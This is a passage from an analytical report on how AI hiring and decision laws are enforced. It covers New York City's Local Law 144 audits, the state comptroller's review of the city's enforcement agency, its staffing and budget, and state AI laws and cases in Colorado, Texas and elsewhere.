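Auditors also struggled to get data. The law applies to employers, but software vendors often hold the records auditors need and have no duty to hand them over. One auditor called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles to compliance, and others mentioned non-disclosure agreements. One client with no record of applicants' sex assumed that half were women because that is roughly true of the American population. Auditors often guessed applicants' race from their names, although the city's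 rules prohibit it. The auditor who complained about vendors also said that anyone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

The interviewees disagreed about who counts as an auditor. The law requires auditors to be independent, but some early audits came from another department of the same employer. Some interviewees both advised companies on their software and audited it, while others thought an independent auditor should give no advice. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

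Most of these interviewees earn money from audits or related services, so they have some reason to want a stricter law that covers more employers. Some of the researchers had also filed comments during the rule-making. However, auditors gain nothing by admitting that audits are easy to manipulate, which makes that claim more credible. The interviews took place in the law's first six months, but the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected up to late 2024 suggest that auditors had still not settled on common methods.

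Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law got clients to think about how they use AI and to write it down. The Cornell team thought this was the most likely way for the law to change the industry.

### Other explanations for the low count

Weak enforcement is the obvious explanation for so few audits, but there are others.

**The law may cover few of the tools employers use.** Fleischer-Black cites studies finding that about 75% of large companies use automated hiring tools. At that rate, about 200 of the 267 employers in the Cornell sample with jobs open in New York used one. The students found 14 audits in that group. If every employer complied, at most about 7% of the 200 used their tools in a way the law covers. That share is low but not implausible, given how the law defines a covered tool. Several clients of Paul White, an auditor, dropped their audits after the final rules came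 out in April 2023, reasoning that humans had enough of a role in their hiring.

Employers made these judgements themselves, and nobody checked them. Only some of the judgements would hold up under investigation. State auditors who later rechecked 32 companies found at least 17 possible violations where DCWP had found one, so the employers' own judgements are not reliable.

**Employers may have stopped using the tools**, which would comply with the law. One company in the Cornell survey said it had done so for jobs in New York City. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the employment lawyer Michael Schulman said he had heard the same from others. But the evidence is only a few anecdotes. Kumarasamy had heard companies discuss the idea in 2023 but did not know whether any had followed through. Fleischer-Black quotes a lawyer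 who thought New York was too big a market for many companies to exclude.

**Lawyers may have advised against publishing.** A published audit can help someone suing for discrimination. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The Cornell team knew of one employer that had taken down a report with impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. Some companies also took "publishing" to mean showing the results only to candidates, which seems to conflict with the rule that employers post the summary on their website.

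If companies withheld only bad results, the published audits should look good, as they did in 2023. But more than half of the later audits contained a ratio below 0.8, so many organisations evidently did publish unflattering results, which counts against a strong version of this theory. Nobody knows how many audits were never published. Withholding an audit of a tool in use is a violation, and an employer would only take that risk if it thought a penalty unlikely, so this explanation depends on weak enforcement.

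**The searchers may have missed audits.** In the Cornell survey, two of the 26 employers that replied had audits that the students had not found. If the students missed audits at the same rate among the other 365 employers, there would be about 28 more, for a rough total of 46, or 12% of the sample. The true figure is probably lower, because employers with audits may have been more likely to reply. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found only 31 organisations with audits. Missed audits can explain part of the gap, but not most of it.

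The narrow definition probably explains more of the missing audits than anything else, and hiring more inspectors would not change that for employers who are truly exempt. For the rest, the count alone is not enough to tell whether the enforcer or the law is weak. It does show that very few employers felt they had to publish when DCWP had received no complaints and brought no enforcement actions, according to a September 2024 Columbia News Service report.

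Renewals are better evidence, because they involve organisations that had already treated the law as relevant to them. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 and could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the other 12 may not have been due for renewal yet, and some organisations may have dropped the tool or made the new report too hard to find. But DCWP could easily have looked into these cases, because it could have found the organisation's name, the tool and the date of the last audit in public documents.

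### Counts since 2023

| Date | Who searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | The Cornell team's pilot, in *Null Compliance* | Audits from 14 employers and 5 software vendors |
| September 2023 | Fleischer-Black | 5 companies |
| October–November 2023 | The Cornell team's main search | 18 of 391 employers |
| September 2024 | Columbia News Service, using a public tracker | 25 companies, two of which had since removed their audits |
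| November 2024 | Gerchick and colleagues | 31 organisations, including some vendors |

The numbers rise slowly, but the searchers used different methods and the later ones had more time, so the increase may not reflect more compliance.

No researchers appear to have published a full count of audits posted after November 2024. For *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also collected audits, but they work for an auditing company and used what they learned to build compliance software. The state comptroller's audit is the only later check of employers, and it covered too few companies to show a trend.

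There are reasons to expect more audits in 2026. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner around the start of the year, and in November WilmerHale advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. Employers who do this may find tools that need an audit, or they may rewrite their procedures so that no tool counts for more than its human reviewers, which would not add to the count of audits. The Cornell team made its archive public, so another group could search the same 391 employers again to see how much has changed.

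## What state auditors found when they checked New York City's enforcer

Unlike researchers who search company websites, government auditors can see what DCWP does with a complaint. In December 2025 the Office of the New York State Comptroller, which also audits city agencies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, the law's first two years. The auditors judged the enforcement ineffective, and their tests show where it failed.

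### How the auditors tested DCWP

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest public account of the audit's methods. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits. DLA Piper, which also published an account of the audit, sells legal advice to employers. Both firms gain if employers expect tougher enforcement, so their predictions deserve some caution, but their accounts of the findings agree on the main points.

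The auditors interviewed staff at DCWP, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and the Commission on Human Rights, and read DCWP's policies on complaints and investigations. They also called 311, the city's services line, posing as complainants. Then they repeated DCWP's check of 32 companies with published bias audits. To see whether the department could have found other leads, they searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that make or use hiring software.

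The state audit is weak evidence of how many employers break the law, because all 32 companies had published a bias audit and so were probably among the more careful employers.

### Complaints that never reached DCWP

The 311 operators misrouted nine of the auditors' 12 test calls (75%), according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They sent eight callers to the state labour department and told one to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt also mention this last caller.

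With only twelve test calls, the true share of misdirected calls could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Even 43% would be bad for an agency that relies on complaints. The test callers also knew what they were complaining about, and a rejected applicant who had never heard of Local Law 144 would probably have had more trouble explaining the problem to an operator.

The auditors also found the instructions for filing a complaint on DCWP's website unclear. The city's system did not log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and DCWP's files often did not include what a complaint was about or its outcome.

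DCWP received very few real complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* and a software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, both put the number at two in two years. Neither is a strong source, but stronger ones are consistent with that figure. Timko and Schmidt describe the volume as extremely low. A DCWP spokesman said in January 2024 that the department had received none, according to *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), published by NYSSCPA, the state's professional body for accountants. Columbia News Service still reported none that September. If all of these are right, both complaints arrived in the last nine or ten months of the audit period.

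DCWP receives far more complaints under other laws it enforces. It received 436 complaints about paid sick leave in 2024, according to *Paid Safe and Sick Leave complaint statistics for 2024* (2025), a citymeetings.nyc summary of a City Council hearing. Another of the site's summaries, *Fair Workweek complaint statistics for recent years* (2025), gives 206 complaints that year under the law on work schedules in fast food and retail. Employees know when a manager has refused them a sick day or changed a shift at the last minute.

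Misrouted 311 calls explain only a small part of this difference. If one caller in four got through, two complaints would mean about eight attempts over two years, so DCWP might have received four complaints a year with perfect routing. Most of the shortfall must come from applicants who never tried to complain. DCWP had done little to publicise the law, and according to the auditors it had not looked into why so few people complained.

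### The second review of 32 companies

DCWP did review some employers without waiting for a complaint. It checked what had been posted by 32 companies that the Cornell team and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as having published bias audits, and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

Several of the 17 instances may involve the same company, so they do not show that more than half of the companies broke the law. No tribunal has ruled on any of them, and some might have an innocent explanation. But even if two thirds turned out not to be violations, about six would remain, compared with the one that DCWP found.

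Timko and Schmidt list four kinds of problem: the quality of the bias audit, the independence of the auditor, the data and methods, and the way the employer posted the results. Detecting them takes different amounts of skill. Any official with a checklist can see whether a summary is posted properly. An official judging independence has to ask what else the auditor sells to the employer or its software vendor. Only the problems with data and methods clearly require statistical training.

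DCWP had a formal procedure, the Enforcement Workbook, and could consult the Office of Technology and Innovation, which has the technical staff that DCWP lacks. According to DLA Piper, DCWP used neither when it decided whether the 32 companies had complied, and the auditors presumed that the same was true of its other reviews. Anyone judging DCWP's enforcement capacity on paper would have counted both as strengths.

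The department also did not track when employers' audits were due for renewal, even for the 32 companies it had already reviewed. It rarely took enforcement action, poorly documented the actions it did take, and did not check whether companies had fixed the problems it raised.

The auditors concluded that Local Law 144 allows DCWP to investigate proactively, contrary to the Cornell team's reading, but found that the agency rarely did.

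### DCWP's reply

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, but accepted that the auditors had offered useful insights. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The table groups the main recommendations that Timko and Schmidt describe.

| What the auditors recommended | DCWP's answer |
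|---|---|
| Publish clear instructions for complaining about a hiring tool | Agreed |
| Train staff across divisions to recognise and route these complaints | Agreed |
| Track each complaint from arrival to outcome | Agreed |
| Consult the Office of Technology and Innovation | Agreed |
| Review bias audits more thoroughly and monitor the yearly requirement | Agreed |
| Use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documents in investigations | Agreed |
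| Research why there are so few complaints | Refused |
| Set up a process for finding violations without a complaint | Refused |
| Fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had found | Refused, though DCWP may review some |

DCWP fully accepted ten recommendations and partly accepted one, which should leave two refusals, but Timko and Schmidt describe three. The last row is probably the partial acceptance, since DCWP left open the possibility of reviewing some of those cases.

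Most of the recommendations DCWP accepted would improve how it handles cases, while those it refused would have brought in more of them. DCWP received two complaints in two years, so better training and tracking would have affected only those two. Its promise to monitor yearly audits could do more, because monitoring doesn't depend on complaints. However, the employers DCWP can monitor most easily are those that have published an audit before, which leaves out any that never have.

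Given the law's narrow definition, DCWP's claim about widespread non-compliance could still be true, but the department was in a poor position to know. It relied on complaints, most of which could not reach it, and on a review that missed most of the problems present. It also refused to study why people do not complain, although such a study would have given it better evidence.

### Whether DCWP had enough staff

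DCWP's claim about resources is easier to check, because the City Council questions the department about its staff every spring. In March 2026 the new commissioner, Levine (2026), reported in *Hearing on Fiscal Year 2027 Preliminary Budget* that DCWP had a budget of $74.7 million and 484 authorised posts, 425 of them filled, and that only 387 of those employees did DCWP's own work. The rest did licensing work for the health department, which pays for 58 of the 484 posts, according to Hearing Hearings' *FY 2027 Preliminary Budget Hearing*, an unofficial record. That leaves 426 posts for DCWP's own work, about 9% of them vacant.

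According to the same record, DCWP had about 40 enforcement lawyers for a city of 8.5 million people, with 20 to 25 working on consumer protection and 18 on worker protection. It also had 48 field inspectors, half of whom dealt with tobacco. None of the published figures shows how many people worked on Local Law 144.

These numbers come from nine months after the audit period ended, but the department's overall vacancy rate had changed little. It was 13.2% in March 2025, according to citymeetings.nyc's *DCWP's overall headcount and vacancy rates* (2025), and about 12% in March 2026.

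The department licenses more than 45,000 businesses, and in 2025 its staff carried out more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations. Complaints can take months to resolve even under the laws it gives priority to. In 2024, sick leave complaints took an average of 153 days.

The City Council also kept giving DCWP new laws to enforce. In September 2025 it extended minimum pay to 20,000 more delivery workers, and Ligia Guallpa, who runs the Worker's Justice Project, complained in Streetsblog NYC's *Agency needs more funding to expand delivery worker protections* (2025) that DCWP would have to enforce the change with no additional capacity. Council Speaker Julie Menin, a former head of the department, made a similar point in City & State's *Mamdani has placed DCWP front and center* (2026): "Bill after bill after bill has been given to DCWP in recent years".

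Hearing Hearings reports that the city's budget office estimated DCWP needed 302 more posts to carry out recently passed laws, equal to 78% of the staff doing the agency's own work. Of these, 170 were for one law, which protects for-hire drivers from being cut off by their apps. Local Law 144 dates from 2021, so enforcing it would compete for staff with enforcing these newer laws. A rule that let agencies fill only one post for every two vacancies made hiring harder still.

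DCWP was short of staff, but that does not explain most of what the auditors found. A careful review of 32 companies at three working days each would take 96 days, less than half a year of one person's time, and the department was already running more than 1,200 investigations a year. It also would not have needed new staff to give 311 operators a correct script or to consult the technical office's experts, who were on another agency's payroll. The best argument on DCWP's side is that managers busy setting up several new programmes may well have put off writing procedures and making sure people followed them, but an extra inspector would not have fixed that.

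Staff numbers matter more for the searches that DCWP refused to do. Its plan for new posts budgets $17.9 million for 181 people, or about $99,000 each. A team of three working only on Local Law 144 would cost roughly $300,000 a year, or 0.4% of the budget the mayor proposed that May. DCWP could afford this, but supporters of every other law it enforces could also ask for a team of three, and it cannot give one to all of them.

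A manager with 18 worker protection lawyers has good reasons to assign them to cases other than those under Local Law 144. A successful sick leave case wins money for a worker, and DCWP collected $4.5 million for workers under the sick leave law in 2025. Levine presented the department's record largely in terms of such payments, which totaled $47.5 million for the year, including $38.9 million from a single settlement with Starbucks. A Local Law 144 case pays the applicant nothing and may begin with a long dispute over whether the law applies.

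The poor reviews and misdirected calls were therefore mainly failures of procedure, and the refusal to look for violations was a choice about priorities when resources were scarce. DCWP does look for violations of laws it prioritizes. It sent more than 55,000 notices to employers when the city expanded its time-off law, and published a data-driven strategy for enforcing that law. In early 2026, it reminded businesses in several industries of their duties in what Levine called a "compliance blitz". A mailing about hiring software would have cost little more than these efforts.

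### New money in 2026

The budget has since grown, though less of the increase will go to enforcement than the total suggests. On 29 May, Levine (2026), in *Hearing on Fiscal Year 2027 Executive Budget*, cited $78.5 million and 561 authorised posts, the most the department has ever had. Its staff had fallen from 425 to 409 since March. DCWP could not yet have filled the 77 posts that were new for the fiscal year starting in July, but 75 of the older posts were also empty.

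The mayor's plan adds 181 posts by fiscal 2029, or 60% of the 302 that the budget office thought the recent laws required. The Council had wanted 271 more posts over three years. Levine said the first 77 posts in the mayor's plan would be for starting work on major new laws. If DCWP uses the new staff as planned, Local Law 144 may get none of them.

New York City Council's *City Council Changes As Adopted* (2026) added $61.1 million to the mayor's May figure for DCWP, bringing the department's final budget to about $139.6 million. On paper, that fulfills the mayor's campaign promise to double the budget to between $130 million and $135 million.

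Most of the increase is probably for NYC Kids RISE, a programme of college savings accounts for kindergartners. The same budget provides $53 million for it, according to the New York City Council (2026). The programme's money passes through DCWP, which has no part in running it. In the preliminary budget that money was $12.7 million, more than a sixth of the department's total. If the whole $53 million also passes through DCWP, about $8 million of the increase is left. That would pay for around 80 people at the average cost in DCWP's plan, if it all went on salaries.

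The citywide figures are consistent with this. Between the May proposal and the final budget, the salary budgets of all city agencies rose by a net $41.4 million, which is less than DCWP's increase alone. *NYC Budget Watch* (2026), by the anti-poverty group FPWA, credits the added money with protecting the department's ability to enforce worker and consumer laws, but that is likely true of only a small part of the money. FPWA also notes that less than a month after the budget passed, the mayor told agencies to find savings of 2.5%. A 2.5% cut at DCWP would be about $3.5 million.

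### Whether DCWP will do what it promised

The department replied to the auditors under its previous leadership, and Levine may reverse some of the refusals. In his prepared testimony in March and May, he described about a dozen cases against storage companies, delivery apps, car dealers and others, but did not mention Local Law 144 or AI. By October he was presenting a city strategy on AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale counts algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. But DCWP appears not to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144 in 2026.

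The City Council may obtain some of the evidence that DCWP declined to gather. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study concerns the tools' effects rather than employers' compliance, so it may not explain why so few applicants complain.

DCWP has acted on an audit before. The New York City Comptroller, whose office is separate from the state comptroller's, credited the department in the *Annual Audit Report FY2023* with strengthening its enforcement of the sick leave law after an earlier audit. Agencies sometimes carry out recommendations they have rejected. In 2025 the city comptroller found that the Equal Employment Practices Commission, which checks city agencies' employment practices, had adopted all three recommendations from a previous audit, although it had disagreed with two and not responded to the third.

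In 2026 the state comptroller's staff checked again how the city governs its own use of AI, and found that it had only partly carried out their 2023 recommendations. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The Office of Technology and Innovation, which responded for the city, said its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. DCWP has promised to consult this office about hiring software.

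The other agencies a rejected applicant might turn to also have backlogs. The state comptroller also published a critical audit of the state labour department, where 311 operators sent most of the test callers. Documented's *New York Department of Labor Not Doing Enough to Stop Child Labor* reports that the auditors told the department to speed up its investigations, label cases accurately and promptly reassign them when an investigator leaves. *Mamdani's Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* (Khafagy, 2026) reports that the city's Commission on Human Rights took an average of 593 days to close a case in 2024. In May 2026 the mayor proposed cutting the commission's budget from $15.7 million to $13.4 million, and the Council then restored $1.6 million.

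## What state budgets and case records show

State auditors could judge DCWP because it had been enforcing Local Law 144 for two years. Most state AI laws are too new for such an audit, but their fiscal notes, the official cost estimates, provide an earlier record. Colorado and Texas both published fiscal notes for laws on AI in decisions about people, and their estimates differ greatly.

### Where five state laws stand

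Colorado never enforced its 2024 AI Act, which would have made companies manage the risk that their AI discriminated against people. The legislature first moved the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025). Elon Musk's AI company xAI then sued to overturn the Act, and the US Department of Justice joined the case. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as a narrower law about transparency and consumer rights. The new law requires companies to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role and how to ask for a human review.

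The new law starts on 1 January 2027, but a court order of 27 April 2026 bars the attorney general from enforcing it yet. Under the order, described in McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, xAI will ask for an injunction within 28 days of the state's final rules. The attorney general may not investigate or bring cases until 14 days after the court decides that request. If the rules are final on 1 January, xAI files on the last day and the court takes 60 days, investigations could start in mid-April. Most companies would then have 60 days to fix a violation, so they could not face a penalty before mid-June, even if the investigation took no time.

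Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a few uses of AI, such as systems built to encourage suicide or crime. It also bans developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and worse results for one group are not enough to prove that intent. By contrast, under a 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026, employers break the law if their AI has the effect of discriminating, whatever they intended. They must also tell workers that they use AI in employment decisions.

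California's privacy agency issued the state's rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that many automated systems will escape the Californian rules because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses. Utah's law, in force since May 2024, deals more with consumer interactions than with decisions. In most cases, a business must disclose that a customer is talking to AI only if the customer asks.

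| State | Who enforces | How cases start | Time to fix a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Attorney general | Mainly complaints | 60 days until 2030, except for knowing or repeated violations |
| Texas | Attorney general | Complaints | 60 days |
| Illinois | Department of Human Rights | A charge from the person affected or from the department's director | None in the Act |
| California | Privacy agency and attorney general | Complaints, audits or the agency's own initiative | The agency decides |
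| Utah | Division of Consumer Protection | Complaints or the division's own enquiries | None in general, though the state can agree one with a company |

Utah's requirement is probably the easiest of these to check, because an official can open a company's chat window and ask whether they are talking to a person. An official in Illinois needs hiring data and a statistician, and one in Texas will usually need internal messages showing what the company intended.

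### Complaints and cure periods

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the text of the Texas Act, requires the attorney general to run an online complaint form. If a complaint arrives through the form, the office may issue a civil investigative demand, which is a formal order to hand over information. The office can use it to request the system's purpose, its training data, its known limits and any other documents the office reasonably needs. The Act does not provide for such a demand without a complaint.

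The law also defines a consumer as someone acting "only in an individual or household context" and excludes people acting in an employment context. Read literally, this means a rejected job applicant is not a consumer and so cannot use the consumer complaint form, even though the ban on intentional discrimination would cover the employer's software. The office might well accept the complaint anyway, but the employer could then dispute the resulting demand. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* avoids this problem by counting employees and resident job applicants as consumers.

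Cure periods weaken deterrence because a firm that fixes the problem on time pays no penalty. If complying costs $10,000 a year and the chance of a notice is 5%, a firm that waits for the notice expects to spend $500 in the first year instead of $10,000. Raising the maximum fine would not change this, since the firm expects to avoid any fine by complying after the notice. Colorado denies the cure period to knowing violators, which should discourage deliberate waiting, but its attorney general has to show that the violation was knowing.

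A notice of violation takes much less work than a lawsuit, which is why persuasion usually suits a small staff. But it helps only if the violation can still be cured. An employer can add a missing notice to its website within 60 days, though that does not help the applicants it rejected the year before.

### How an official estimate reaches zero

To write a fiscal note, legislative staff ask the affected agencies how much work a bill will create, then accept or change their answers. The note counts only new costs. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) included no new money for the attorney general's department to enforce the 2024 Act. The staff expected a minimal increase in work, which the department could handle with its existing money. For the courts, they assumed that "developers and deployers will abide by the law" and that few cases would follow. This reasoning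 is circular, since how many firms obey depends partly on enforcement.

The 2024 staff also misjudged what the law would cost the state's own agencies, because they assumed it did not apply to any existing state computer system. The courts disagreed and asked for 7.6 posts, mostly in probation, where software gives people risk scores. By August 2025, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1009 Fiscal Note* (2025), the state's technology office wanted 33 posts and $5.4 million a year to review its systems. Software companies had meanwhile built generative AI into ordinary office products. These are the costs of complying with the law, so they don't directly measure the capacity to enforce it, but they show how quickly an estimate of zero can prove wrong.

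Agencies can also overestimate what they need, since they have an obvious reason to ask for staff. The courts' figure assumed that the Act covered nearly anything done on a computer. The legislature eventually gave the courts half a post, out of the seven they had requested by then.

Once one note leaves out a cost, later notes tend to leave it out too. In 2025, staff started from the current budget, assuming it already included what agencies needed to begin carrying out the 2024 Act. They told agencies to seek anything more through the yearly budget process. Staff started from the existing budget again for the replacement law.

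That law did get some money. Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) shows the estimate falling from $100,403 and 0.8 of a post to $46,190 and 0.4 of a post after the attorney general's department sent new information. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) allots the 0.4 to one lawyer to consult the public and write the rules. This comes to about 100 working days for a law covering education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. From the following year the figure is zero, and the department must handle AI complaints alongside its other consumer complaints.

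By a rough calculation, the zero leaves out about a year's work for one person. This assumes the department receives 50 AI complaints a year, spends one day on each and investigates three companies for 60 days each, for a total of 230 days. Based on the note's figures, a full-time lawyer costs about $141,000, including benefits and overheads. Colorado could easily afford that, and without it the 230 days will have to come out of time for other consumer cases.

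### The Texas estimate

Texas officials expected far more work from a law with fewer duties. In the Texas Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025), the attorney general's office asked for 12 positions: four lawyers, two data analysts, two legal assistants, a compliance analyst, an investigator, a programmer and a systems administrator. It also asked for $4 million a year for outside experts and about $4.1 million in the first year for technology, including a complaint system and case management software.

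| Bill | Posts for the attorney general | Yearly cost after the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 AI Act | 0 | $0 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 0.4 in the first year, then 0 | $0 |
| Texas, AI act of 2025 | 12 | About $5.35 million, plus benefits |

Texas's population, about five times Colorado's, cannot explain a gap this large. The Texas office estimated the cost of a team able to investigate and go to trial, while Colorado's department estimated the cost of the extra work on top of what its staff already did. The Texas figure also looks more like the office's standard idea of a new unit than a careful forecast of cases, because the office had asked for exactly 12 posts, with a similar mix of jobs, when the Legislature was considering a privacy bill in 2023.

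The Texas estimate also doesn't show that anyone was hired. The bill provided no money, and the budget board noted that no agency would have to carry it out without a specific appropriation. The clearest sign that the attorney general's office has done something is that it takes AI complaints. Its web page *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* directs them to the form for privacy complaints. Sharing a form is cheap and sensible, but it is weak evidence that the state paid for the new system or the 12 people.

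Part of the estimate was for helping companies, not for enforcement. This part covered eight more posts and $3 million a year in technology costs at the Department of Information Resources, which runs a sandbox programme that lets companies test AI products without the usual licences. The department has requested about $7.1 million for AI work in 2028–29, according to Industry Insider's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI*.

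The 2020 ballot measure that created California's privacy agency guarantees it $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living, so the agency's budget does not depend on an estimate for each new set of rules. But that money has to pay for enforcing the whole privacy law, and automated decisions are a small part of it.

### The case records, and what a zero can mean

Colorado's attorney general has brought no case under the 2024 Act or its replacement. The court order was still blocking enforcement in October 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. California has no cases under its automated-decision rules either, because companies do not have to follow them until January. The lack of cases is therefore not evidence that either state's enforcer is weak.

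Texas is more informative, because its Act has been in force for eleven months. The attorney general appears to have announced no case under it. Few people may have broken the law, since it bans only intentional harms, or victims may not have complained. The office may also have cases that the public cannot see. It told consumers in an older guide, *The Consumer Complaint Process*, that it does not act on every complaint and will neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The matter also ends if a company fixes the problem within 60 days of receiving a notice, so some of the law's successes would leave no public case.

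Illinois treats a complaint about AI as an ordinary discrimination charge, so nobody can count the AI cases unless the department marks them. Colorado will publish better evidence from January 2028, when its attorney general must start reporting to the legislature each year on enforcement actions. The first report will cover a year in which enforcement may have been possible for only a few months, so a low number of actions would be unsurprising.

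The federal government has given states another reason to hold back. When the governor of Texas signed the state's Act in June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and states that ignored it would have lost federal money. In the Texas Office of the Governor's *Message* on the signing, he told agencies to protect that funding if the ban passed. The US Senate soon removed the ban from the bill, but in December 2025 the White House ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws, and the Justice Department then took part in the Colorado case. Defending a law in court uses the same small staff that would otherwise enforce it.

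Colorado's attorney general also promised, in the cover letter to the draft rules, to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise is not binding and does not define those violations. The Chamber wanted at least a year's delay or a formal grace period. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, joined two consumer groups in asking for stronger rules. The Chamber is right that the promise is loose, particularly as Colorado gets a new attorney general in January 2027. But a firm that believes the letter has little reason to worry about careless violations, which are likely to be the most common kind.

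### Cases under older consumer law

Attorneys general have had more success with laws that do not mention AI. Every state bans deceptive business practices, and a company that exaggerates what its software can do may break that ban. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Hendershot Cowart, a Texas law firm, describes the settlement as the first of its kind. Pieces had advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000, which the state considered probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing, paid no fine, and agreed to explain its accuracy figures and warn customers about possible harms.

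The Texas lawyers could ask what evidence supported a public claim, without having to prove discrimination or analyze the model. An office with a few good lawyers and some expert advice can do this. But the method depends on a company having claimed something, and an employer that quietly screens out older applicants has usually promised them nothing.

States can also use older laws against AI discrimination. In July 2025 Massachusetts's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, partly over an AI model used to decide who got loans. The office alleged that the company had failed to test the model for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. Massachusetts has no general AI law like Colorado's, so the office used consumer protection and fair lending rules. The case is good evidence that a state can police AI in lending without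 a new statute. Lending is an easier place to start, though, because lenders already have to keep records and give reasons for refusals.

Texas has used this approach most often. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) describes Attorney General Ken Paxton using the state's broad Deceptive Trade Practices Act well beyond its traditional uses, against Roblox, TikTok, Sony and others. In August 2025 his office sent formal demands to two chatbot developers whose products it suspected of posing as licensed therapists, according to Hudson Cook's *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers*.

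The largest case came in October 2026, when Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kite (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, reports that the suit relies on consumer protection law. Some of the alleged conduct, such as encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves, is close to what the state's new AI act bans. But under that act, the state would have to show that OpenAI intended this result, and OpenAI would first get 60 days to fix the problem, so it isn't surprising that the state's lawyers chose the older law.

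The suit has no result yet, and it shows a risk of leaving enforcement to elected officials. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Paxton was running for the US Senate with heavy support from Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Texas had taken no action against Musk over sexualised deepfakes made with his chatbot, Grok, although California had opened an investigation. The allegations against OpenAI may still be true, but the choice of defendant is weak evidence of which companies do the most harm.

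### Buying and sharing skill

Few states can employ a permanent team of machine learning specialists, so they hire outside experts when a case needs them. Such experts made up about three quarters of the yearly cost in the Texas attorney general's estimate. At an illustrative $500 an hour, $4 million buys 8,000 hours, or roughly four people working full time for a year. The experts can examine a model, explain it to the lawyers and testify in court, but they cannot find the cases. The same estimate included only one investigator.

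States can also hire outside lawyers. Klibanoff reports that outside counsel represent Texas in the OpenAI suit and in much of Paxton's other technology litigation. Some of these lawyers work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the state recovers, and an amendment proposed to the Texas Legislature in 2025 was meant to pay them from recovered money. This arrangement lets a state sue a very large company without budgeting for the case. But lawyers paid this way will prefer rich defendants and large claims, so they would not be interested in a single curable violation of the Texas AI act, which carries a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000.

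A court can also supply expertise as part of the remedy. Texas has asked for an order requiring OpenAI to get approval for new models from a court-appointed evaluator. If the judge agrees, specialists not employed by the state would do the technical checking. A court would probably hesitate to grant the request, since it amounts to a licensing system that the legislature never passed.

Sharing costs between states makes sense because employers across the country buy the same hiring software. If an expert analysis of a popular tool costs $500,000, ten states can pay $50,000 each. In April 2025, California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of seven states, including Colorado's, formed a consortium to share expertise and coordinate investigations under their privacy laws. Differences between state laws limit how far this can go for AI. An analysis showing that a tool rejects more Black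 applicants could support a case in Illinois, but in Texas the state would also need evidence of intent, and in Colorado the first question would be whether the employer had sent the right notice.

States get some help from AI companies. In November 2025 the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah set up an AI task force that included OpenAI and Microsoft. Officials can learn a lot from the people who build these systems, but they would need another source of advice when investigating either company.

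## Which EU countries have authorities ready to enforce

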